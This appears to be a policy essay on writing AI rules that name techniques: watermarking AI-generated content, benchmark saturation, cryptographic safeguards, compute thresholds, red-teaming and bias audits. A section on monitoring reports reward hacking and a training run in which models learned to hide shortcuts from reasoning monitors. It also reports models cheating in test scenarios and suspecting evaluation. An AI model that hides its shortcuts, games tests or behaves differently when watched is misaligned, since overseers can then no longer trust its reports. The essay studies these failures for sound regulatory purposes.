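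Watermarks are more robust than metadata, since they stay in the content when the file changes. Their main weakness is that each technique generally needs its own detector, so one company's software will not find another company's mark.

Fingerprinting and logging help identify AI-generated content without adding anything to it. With fingerprinting, the provider stores a condensed description of each output and later compares a suspect image with the stored descriptions. This can work even after someone has altered the image. With logging, which suits text better, the provider keeps the output word for word. Both need a growing database that outsiders can search only with the provider's help, and a log of everything a system has written raises privacy problems. Under the Code, both are optional, and a provider can use them only alongside other techniques.

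### From the March draft to the final text

The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (March 2026) would have required another imperceptible watermark in audio, images and video, which any software could read. It would identify the provider's detector and the file's metadata record. If the metadata went missing, a journalist could still use the watermark to find the right detector. The drafters accepted that a mark that anyone could read could not be secure, and exempted it from the requirement to resist attacks.

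In its response to the draft, Google asked for the public mark to be deleted. It argued that the technology was unproven at scale and for some media, such as audio, and that the hidden watermark was already a sufficient backup for lost metadata. It also objected that a human-readable mark would go beyond Article 50(2), although the draft had described the public mark as imperceptible. The argument about scale is the strongest. The argument about backup overlooks the purpose of the public mark, because a hidden watermark helps only people who know which detector to run.

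In the final Code, the public mark is one of four ways to make watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. A provider can embed this "signpost", adopt a standard method for sending queries to the right detector, join a shared detection service open to other signatories, or find another solution that works comparably well. The final text does not explain why the drafters relaxed the requirement, so Google's objections are only a possible cause. Interoperability is being introduced in stages because, according to the text, standards for it exist so far only for signed metadata.

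The drafters also dropped a repository of watermark information that providers would have built with the Commission. They replaced a vague exemption for text too short to watermark reliably with a threshold of 200 tokens. In March, each mark had to meet the quality requirements, but in the final version the marks have to meet them in combination. This makes more sense if two are used because each has a weakness.

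Google did not get everything it wanted. It had asked for a single mandatory mark, with the named techniques as examples, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* still requires two layers. The Code also keeps the duty to offer a detector, normally free of charge. Google argued that Article 50(2) requires content to be "detectable" and does not oblige anyone to supply the tool. Officials maintain on the Code's web page that the Code adds no obligations to the Act. Google's reading fits the literal wording, but a watermark that nobody outside the company can check is of little use to the public. A legislature that wants a public detector should expressly require one.

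### China and California

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, require services whose output could mislead the public to add visible or audible labels. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, prescribes the form of these labels. For example, the height of the lettering on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. Providers must also put a hidden record in the file's metadata containing their name or code and a reference number for the content. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

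They also require online platforms to check uploaded files for the record and tell users if it is there. If the record is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other signs of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, specifies what information the mark must contain but leaves the technique open. It covers providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, and it excludes text. Their images, video and audio must carry a hidden disclosure of the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers can use metadata, a watermark or another technique, as long as the disclosure is consistent with widely accepted industry standards and the provider's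 own free detector can read it. The disclosure must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Providers must also let users add a visible label.

| | EU Code | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique for the hidden mark | Signed metadata and a watermark | Metadata; watermark encouraged | Open |
| Content of the hidden mark | That AI made or altered the content; more is optional | Fixed fields, including provider and reference number | Provider, system and version, time, identifier |
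| Durability | Tests after ordinary changes and for resistance to attack | No required level, but a ban on malicious removal | Permanent or extremely hard to remove, where feasible |
| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve metadata | Must check for the record and label content | From 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data and show it |

Each of these texts is specific about a different part of the problem. Compliance with China's rules is the easiest to check, because inspectors can measure the label and read the metadata fields. But a record kept only in metadata is easily lost, and the rules do not require providers to sign it digitally. California requires marks to be durable, but the statute has no test for when a mark is hard enough to remove. The EU Code is the most useful to engineers, but it relies on companies to sign up and on platforms to preserve metadata voluntarily.

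### Marks in everyday use

Adoption was low before these duties applied. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators for *Missing the Mark* (2025) and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38%. That figure is a baseline, not a measure of compliance with Article 50(2).

Commitments have grown since then. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part of the Code for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or Midjourney, both of which offer popular image generators. Non-signatories must still comply with Article 50(2), but they have to show compliance by other means. A signature is only a promise to mark content, so somebody would have to repeat the 2025 study to find out how much practice has changed.

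In October 2025, The Washington Post tested what happens when people repost marked content by uploading an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social media services. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. One video is a small sample, but the result shows that good marking by the provider can achieve very little if platforms discard or ignore the mark. According to Garina, under the Commission's draft guidelines the AI Act's labelling duties generally do not apply to platforms that merely host other people's content.

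How well watermarks survive ordinary editing is harder to establish. The Code requires providers to measure detection errors after changes such as compression, cropping, format conversion, or printing and scanning. But there are no common benchmarks yet, so each provider may use its own, and their error rates may not be comparable. In its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026), WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, asked for public summaries of the test results. The final Code only requires providers to give compliance documents to the authorities on request. Outside researchers can test the free detectors, but they may not see the companies' own results.

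### The case for naming a technique here

For most safeguards, a developer can adopt a better method on its own. If it finds a better way to stop its model from helping hackers, the public benefits even if no other developer adopts it. Marking AI-generated content is different because the person who checks an image usually doesn't know which system made it, and a mark is only useful if that person's software can find and read it.

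Without a shared approach, a fact-checker has to try each company's watermark detector in turn, as IPTC (2026) notes. This is slow and produces false alarms. Suppose 95 providers each had their own detector, and each detector wrongly flagged one unmarked image in a thousand. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one detector would flag a genuine photograph would be 1 − 0.999⁹⁵, or about 9%, even though each detector could meet a strict reliability standard. A signpost reduces the problem by directing the fact-checker to a single detector.

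Competition alone may not produce a shared format. Each company pays to adapt its own system, while most of the benefit goes to people who check content from other companies. A company may also prefer a format that works best with its own products. A law or code can solve this problem by naming a common format, even if another would have worked equally well.

Google's main counterargument is that interoperability can weaken security. It told the drafters that attackers find closed, proprietary watermarks harder to analyse, and that robustness and reliability should come first. It also warned that prescribing techniques could bind companies to methods that soon become outdated. These are good reasons not to require everyone to use the same watermark, but weaker reasons to reject a shared signpost or a standard way to query detectors, since companies can still keep their watermarks secret and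 replace them. The final Code largely follows this division, as it requires recognised standards for metadata and will require some common route to the watermark detectors, but lets providers choose their own watermarks.

### Drafting the clause

A drafter who names a technique should state the objective next to it. The Code requires two layers "so long as" no single technique can meet the four requirements, so a reader can see what the second layer is for. An instruction simply to apply two marks would allow two that fail in the same circumstances, such as two metadata records that both disappear in a screenshot.

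The text should also make clear whether the technique is a minimum, an example or a complete answer. The March draft mixed "optional", "encouraged" and "recommended", and Google complained that companies could not tell whether these meant different things. The final Code specifies that "will" introduces a mandatory measure, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce voluntary ones. An equivalence clause also lets a provider use another technique if it achieves at least the same level of all four qualities. Google had asked of the March version, "At least the same as what?" The final wording refers back to the Code's own requirements, but these don't give figures for "low error rates" or "a high level of reliability", so a provider with a new method still can't be sure what it has to match.

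The clause therefore needs a test. At a minimum, it should specify what content providers test the marks on, how they alter that content first, and which errors they count. Missed marks and false alarms need separate figures, because a detector that flags everything never misses a mark. If nobody yet knows what error rate is achievable, the drafter can specify the test method first and set the maximum error rate later.

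Exceptions are easier to apply if the text gives the reason for each. The Code allows a single mark for certain systems built into closed, mainly instructional products, provided that technical measures keep the output from leaving the product. If the manufacturer of a training machine adds a button for exporting its spoken instructions, the output can leave the product and the exception no longer applies. Plain text needs no metadata because it can't carry any, but if the system exports the same words as a PDF, which can carry metadata, they need a signed record.

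A clause for image generators might combine these elements as follows:

> So that people can find out whether AI made an image, a provider shall at least (a) attach a signed record in an open format listed by the regulator, and (b) embed a watermark and a public pointer to a free detector for that watermark. The provider shall test the marks together on the regulator's sample of marked and unmarked images, before and after compression, cropping and screen capture. It shall report missed marks and false alarms separately. The provider may use another method that does at least as well in the same test and that the public can check as easily. Point (a) does not apply to file formats that cannot hold a record.

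The clause leaves the choice of watermark open but specifies the parts that other people's tools depend on. The regulator then has to maintain the list of formats and the sample of images.

WITNESS points out that private individuals can generate images with open-weight models, which anyone can download, without having any duty to mark them. It wanted developers to build marking into these models during training, and hosting sites to make sure that the models they distribute retain it. Google opposed even a voluntary provision on model-level marking, arguing that current methods are less robust and reduce output quality. The final Code encourages model developers to add watermarking at that level but does not require it.

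## When a named technique stops working, and how to write for revision

A clause that names a test or a watermark reflects what engineers knew at the time of drafting. Models, attacks and research change while the wording stays the same, so a developer can keep complying after the technique has lost most of its value. A test may stop distinguishing between models, a new attack may defeat a safeguard, or a numerical measure may stop tracking the danger it stands for.

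### Tests that stop telling models apart

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It measures general reasoning rather than danger, but it shows how quickly a test can go from too hard to too easy. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the testers score each level by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the model needed and squaring the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. A model that needs fewer actions than the human gets no extra credit, so the test cannot measure any improvement beyond that point.

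| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In March, Gemini had the best score of any leading model, at 0.37%. The September figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The foundation also verified the November scores, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

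Suppose a law had required extra safeguards for every model that scored above 50% on a named test. In March it would have covered no models. By December its coverage would have depended on the test setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. A text that names a test therefore needs to name the setup as well. For a dangerous ability, the safer choice is the strongest setup an attacker could realistically build.

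Developers can also train for a test once they know its format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The model nearly quadrupled the previous record of 7.8%, but it improved on its predecessor by much less on a private set of similar puzzles. ARC Prize credits better reasoning for the record. The smaller gain on the private set is weak evidence that practice also contributed, and a law that names a public test would give developers another reason to practise for it.

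A dangerous-capability test that every model passes still has some use. If all new models can complete nearly every task in a regulator's intrusion test, the regulator knows that they all need safeguards, but no longer which need the strongest. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. This suspicion weakens any duty that a developer can satisfy with an evaluation before release.

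### Safeguards that new attacks overtake

A security duty might require a developer to encrypt its model with a named algorithm whenever it sends a copy between data centres. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. A discovery like this can make a safeguard outdated in a day, with no gradual decline for a regulator to notice.

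The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre knows more. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the discovery was "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. A legislature could not tell from these statements whether a statute that named an algorithm needed changing, which is a good reason to let an agency with access to the details make the change.

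The remedy is to move to "post-quantum" algorithms, which cryptographers designed to withstand attacks from both conventional and quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised a schedule for the move on 27 October. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* explains that users may keep the older public-key algorithms after 2030 only if they accept some risk, and may not use them for protection under NIST standards after 2035. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December, 37 days after finalising the schedule, NIST said it would publish a faster one but gave no new dates.

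Other bodies disagreed about the pace. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told those responsible for national security systems to speed up immediately. The NCSC told organisations to keep to its existing timetable, with the most important work finished by the start of 2031, and recommended "a measured approach" for most users. Whitehouse said the timetable was under review but sufficient. Both governments agreed that there was no immediate and widespread threat, so the disagreement was over how much delay is tolerable, which cryptography alone can't settle.

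Changing the text is also quicker than changing the systems it covers. NIST found that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full integration into computer systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA warned that some hardware components may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and asked for systems with enough spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. NIST (2025) uses the term "crypto agility" for the general ability to replace algorithms while preserving security and keeping systems running.

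A drafter can directly require developers to be able to switch algorithms. For example, a duty could require developers to use an algorithm on the regulator's current list and to be able to switch to another listed one within 90 days. An inspector could check that they can switch by asking for a trial.

The list should not simply follow the newest research. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a law that had named HAWK as the modern choice would have needed amending before the scheme was fully deployed. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, IBM's Vadim Lyubashevsky also advised against premature changes because they could do more harm than good. He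 was responding to other Anthropic papers, which described a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. The attack would need far more computing than any realistic machine could supply.

### Numbers that drift away from the danger

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is ten times higher. These thresholds become outdated because developers learn to get more from each operation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months.

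At that rate the requirement falls tenfold (3.3 halvings) in about 27 months. EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. If the trend has continued in the three years since, a model that would have needed 10²⁵ operations at that time now needs about 4 × 10²³, and the presumption no longer covers it. The estimate is uncertain, and progress on dangerous abilities may be faster or slower than on the text prediction that the researchers measured.

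Meanwhile, developers spend more on training, so more models exceed the threshold. A legislature that wants to cover only the few most advanced models has to raise the threshold as the industry grows, while one that wants to cover every model above a fixed level of danger has to lower it as training becomes more efficient. If the statute doesn't specify which goal the legislature has, an agency has no basis for choosing the next threshold.

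A threshold based only on training also leaves out part of a model's ability, because a model can often solve harder problems if it has more computing power while it works on an answer. In the EU's safety code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider the computing resources available when people use the model.

Wang and colleagues make a more basic objection, that computing power and model size are often poor stand-ins for the harms that arise in particular uses. Regulators are drawn to these measures partly because a general-purpose model's many uses have little else in common. Updating the number would not answer the objection, because it concerns what the law measures.

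*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using training compute for a narrower purpose. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a regulator can use it at little expense to decide which models deserve a closer look. The paper does not recommend using it to determine which safeguards a model needs. This division is reasonable, provided that the law can also reach a dangerous model below the threshold. The EU Act lets the European Commission designate such a model on other grounds, and lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. California's definition of a frontier model depends on training compute alone.

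### Twenty years of password rules

Password rules show how long a technique can stay in use after the experts who recommended it change their minds. In 2004, NIST published a guideline on electronic authentication that estimated a password's strength in bits, each of which doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. It gave an ordinary eight-character password 18 bits, and up to 6 more if users had to include capitals and characters other than letters. By this estimate, the rule made a password up to 64 times harder to guess. The guideline also limited the chance of a successful guess over a password's lifetime, which gave organisations a reason to make people change it.

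Users responded predictably, capitalising the first letter and putting a digit or an exclamation mark at the end, so attackers learned to try those patterns first. Compulsory password changes worked little better. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied more than 7,700 university accounts. For 17% of them, an attacker who knew an old password could guess its replacement in fewer than five tries.

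In 2017 NIST reversed its advice and told organisations that they should not impose rules about character types or make people change passwords at regular intervals, but should require a change if there is evidence that someone has obtained the password. In 2025 it changed "should not" to "shall not". Yet the June 2024 edition of the payment card industry's security standard, published seven years after the reversal, still required a mix of letters and digits. It also still required a change every 90 days where a password was the only check on a user, unless the organisation continually assessed the account's security.

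Each text that copies a technique has to be revised separately. A drafter can avoid this by referring to an outside standard "as amended", but that lets whoever writes the standard make part of the law. Some legal systems restrict the practice. When a US federal agency incorporates an outside document into its regulations, for example, the reference covers only the approved edition, not later revisions.

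### How much of the time a text is out of date

Suppose a named technique stays useful for L months, and replacing it in the text takes another R months after it fails. The text is then out of date for R months of every L + R month cycle, or R/(L + R) of the time.

| Technique stays useful for | Replacement takes 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 67% | 80% |
| 12 months | 20% | 50% | 67% |
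| 60 months | 5% | 17% | 29% |

If a technique works for only a year, a legislature that needs two years to amend a statute will have an outdated text two-thirds of the time. An agency that can amend its rules in three months will have an outdated text a fifth of the time. If the technique works for five years, even the legislature's text will be current most of the time.

ARC-AGI-3 would fall near the top of the table. With the adapted setup, it went from almost unsolved to a score of 99.9% in about five months. According to Faisal, its makers plan to release a successor in the first quarter of 2027, four to seven months after that score. A law tied to the latest version would be out of date for between 44% and 58% of the cycle, even if it adopted the new version on the day of its release. The password technique was out of date for 35% of the time if it was useful for 13 years, from 2004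 to 2017, and then stayed in the payment standard for seven more. The figure rises to 70% if the technique had already failed in 2010, when Zhang and colleagues published their results.

The formula makes slow procedures look better than they are, because it assumes that each replacement is new when it enters the text. If drafters choose a technique at the start of a two-year procedure and it stays useful for only one year, it fails before the law takes effect, and the text is never up to date. Drafters can shorten R by starting work before the old technique fails.

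Somebody also has to notice that a technique has failed, or faster drafting will help little. With one review a year, a failure at a random moment goes unnoticed for six months on average. If replacement then takes three months, a technique that lasts a year is out of date for 9 of every 21 months, or 43% of the time. If an incident report reveals the failure within a month, that falls to 4 of every 16 months, or 25%.

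The model includes the number of months but not the harm done in them. An outdated reporting form may cause some inconvenience over a year, while a broken encryption algorithm could let someone steal an AI model in an afternoon.

### Four ways to keep a text current, and what they cost

When a duty refers to the state of the art, the required level rises as practice improves, without waiting for the text to be amended. Samwald and colleagues require the safety frameworks that developers write under the EU code to be "at least state-of-the-art". They also expect the same of many individual measures, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This makes the duty harder to apply, since a developer and a regulator may disagree about which method is the most advanced. And if every known defence against jailbreaks is weak, a developer can meet the duty by using the best of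 them and still have a dangerous model.

A power to amend by regulation keeps the wording specific but lets a faster body change it. The Commission can alter the EU's computing threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Under California's weaker arrangement, the Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update definitions such as that of a frontier model, but only the legislature can make the change. This slower procedure protects against an agency that wants to relax the law under pressure from industry, but it can also leave a good recommendation unadopted for years.

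A technique with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it, so the legislature no longer has to notice that it has failed. The date is hard to choose. Specialists wrote NIST's October schedule and still had to reopen it in December. An expiry clause also needs a fallback, or developers will have no duty at all if the replacement is late. NIST's two stages are a useful pattern because a period of use at one's own risk gives warning before the ban. For an AI safeguard, the text could let a developer use an expiring technique for another year if it shows that the technique still works on its own model.

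Reviews on set events tie revision to evidence. Under Measure 1.3 of the EU code, a developer must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. Otherwise it must do so within 12 months, counting from the model's release. The examples of such grounds include:

- a material change in how the company develops models, if it could foreseeably make the risk from one of them unacceptable
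- serious incidents or near misses that point to an unacceptable risk, including ones that involve similar models from other companies
- safeguards that have become less effective or are likely to, or models whose capabilities or tendencies have changed.

The reassessment must cover the next 12 months as well as current practice. If the company then updates the framework, it must record what it changed and why, with a version number and a date, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. This record lets the Office check whether the company removed a safeguard shortly before a difficult release.

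Measure 1.3 has two gaps. The developer decides whether it has reasonable grounds, and it may be slow to conclude that its own safeguards have failed. A statute could remove that discretion for some named events, such as the publication of a method that defeats the safeguard in a regulator's test. The measure also covers only updates to developers' frameworks. If a technique written into the Code itself becomes outdated, someone other than the developer has to amend the Code.

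### The case against constant revision

Frequent amendments weaken what Schuett and colleagues count as the main strengths of specific rules, certainty and ease of enforcement. A developer may spend a year building a safeguard and find that the list has changed before the safeguard is ready. Inspectors have to learn each new version, and a company accused of a breach can argue about which version applied.

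This objection is strongest for techniques that are expensive to install. A company that buys encryption hardware needs to know how long it can use it, and the NCSC's decision to keep its 2031 date helps by leaving existing plans intact. The objection is much weaker for tests. The adapted run of GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $4,100, so switching to a new test of that size would cost a developer little. A drafter can therefore allow frequent changes to the list of tests but require years of notice for changes to hardware, except in emergencies.

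Certainty can also do harm. The old password advice gave organisations 13 years of stable rules, which helped spread a practice that did little for security. Companies need to know when the text can change and how long they will have to adapt so that they can plan. A law can guarantee this without guaranteeing that any particular technique will stay in the text. It could limit ordinary changes to one date a year and require each test to be judged by the version in force when the developer began it. It could also protect a developer that followed an outdated list in good faith from penalties for past conduct, while still requiring the developer to fix the safeguard once the regulator gave notice that it no longer worked.

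## When a named technique is carried out only in form

A developer complies in form only when it uses a required technique that still works, but does little to reduce the risk the duty was meant to reduce. It can run a test and ignore the result, improve the number an inspector looks at while the danger stays the same or grows, or read the law's definitions so narrowly that they don't cover its product. These problems need different fixes, since a harder test won't help if the developer ignores the results.

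### Red-teaming that changes no decision

Red-teaming means paying people to try to make a model misbehave before outsiders do. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to conduct and document this work, which it calls "adversarial testing". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the US government their red-team results, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither text specified how many testers to use, how long they should work or what result should delay a release.

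In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared real exercises and the research literature, and found that practice varied widely. The exercises differed in their purpose, in what the testers attacked, in the testers' skills and resources, and in the decisions that the results informed. "Adversarial testing" can mean two people using a chat window for a weekend, or fifty specialists spending three months on a version of the model without safeguards. The smaller team's report will probably look better because the team will find fewer flaws.

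The headline figure is often an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that differences in these rates often come from how testers measure rather than how good the attacks are. Suppose a safeguard fails once in a hundred attempts, and the attempts are independent. A tester who tries each harmful request once will report a rate of 1%, while one who tries each request 50 times, and counts it if any attempt works, will report 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The second figure is closer to the success rate of a patient attacker.

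Readers often can't tell which kind of figure they have. To judge a claim that outside testers found a model gave no dangerous help with weapons, they would need the test protocol, the threshold for "dangerous" and the reasons for choosing it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasons. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by independent bodies. Yet outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims, because key sections were redacted and the tests relied heavily on internal methods.

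The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors to list their safety claims and disclose the evidence for each. Authors would normally publish enough for others to rerun the test. If publication would help attackers, approved reviewers would examine the material in private. If even private review were impossible, authors could mention the claim as background but could not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release. This last rule is the most useful for a legislature, because a company could keep its evidence secret but could not then rely on the claim. A conference can only reject papers, but a regulator could apply the rule to the evidence that developers submit under Article 55.

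Reproducible tests don't guarantee that anybody acts on the results. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes with some unease that Google's model card for that model states that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". This implies that a bad enough result would have stopped the launch, but doesn't specify how bad. Google's separate safety report links testing to a decision more clearly. The company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching Google's threshold for significant help with cyberattacks, so it introduced new safeguards.

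A legislature can require developers to link an exercise's findings to their decisions about release and safeguards. Before the exercise, the developer would record which findings would delay the release or require a new safeguard. Afterwards, it would record what the testers found and what it changed. If ten exercises in a row lead to no changes, the safeguards may be good, but the regulator has a reason to examine how the developer runs the exercises.

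### An indicator that improves while the danger does not

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misconduct. One form of misconduct is reward hacking, where a model earns a good score through a shortcut, such as tampering with the tests for a program it was supposed to repair. A law might require developers to monitor this reasoning and report how often such signs appear.

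An accident at Google shows how misleading that figure could be. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

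| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the total rose by the same 26%, to 1,260. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. These counts are rough because the 26% refers to features of the solutions, not to confirmed shortcuts. But an inspector who looked only at the wording would have seen a large improvement while hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

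In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it is a single comparison. Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors, and a law could make this a condition of relying on monitors.

That condition would not be enough on its own. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open-source models trained with a common setting that discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. The setting does not specifically penalise mentioning shortcuts, yet the models learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning described solving the task properly.

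Measuring the conduct itself is safer. The security company Gray Swan counts how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 10% or more for several other models. A regulator that relied on such a test would need scenarios that developers had not seen. Otherwise developers could train models for the test, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to limit their emissions only when they detected an emissions test.

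### New York's missing bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, a company can avoid a named technique through the law's definitions. Since July 2023, employers that use certain hiring software have had to get a yearly "bias audit" from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor divides the share of each group that advances by the share for the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so even an employer that completes the audit can publish a very poor result and still comply.

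For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a search that lasted more than a year and had found 116 audits by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

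The lack of published audits may not mean that employers are widely disobeying the law, which covers only software that serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making". Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and only one be covered, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that the definition doesn't apply, or may have an audit it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

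Employers also have a reason to hide a bad audit. The researchers put the theoretical maximum for the city's fines at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could support a much more expensive discrimination claim. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many products on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published results are therefore probably better than typical results.

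Even a published audit may be reassuring only because data are missing. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data on applicants' sex and race could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Suppose the records show that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advanced, a ratio of 0.84. If another 40 women did not state their sex and only 10 of them advanced, then 52 of 140 women advanced in all, and the true ratio is 0.74.

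For software that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi et al., 2023) argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1. But if men have the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews the top 20 applicants, it will interview no women. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

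Enforcement was weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies. When the New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same number of companies, they found 17 potential violations the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In their audit, published in December 2025, they called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has since agreed to most of the recommendations. The law had relied on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about software if they don't know an employer is using it.

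Better inspections would help, but the definition also needs to change. A law could require every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it is exempt. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors could check a sample of the explanations. A central public register, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would also stop employers from replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address, as some have done.

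AI developers can use definitions in the same way. Fortune reported that OpenAI did not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because, the company said, the model was "not a frontier model". Publishing such reports was a voluntary practice, not a statutory duty, but a statute that applied to "frontier models" without defining them would let developers avoid its obligations in the same way.

### Human oversight as a safeguard

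Under New York's definition, an employer may escape the duty by giving a person's judgement enough weight. Other laws make human judgement the safeguard. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It mentions "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An inspector can easily confirm that an employee reviews each decision and has the power to reverse it, but it is harder to confirm that the employee notices errors.

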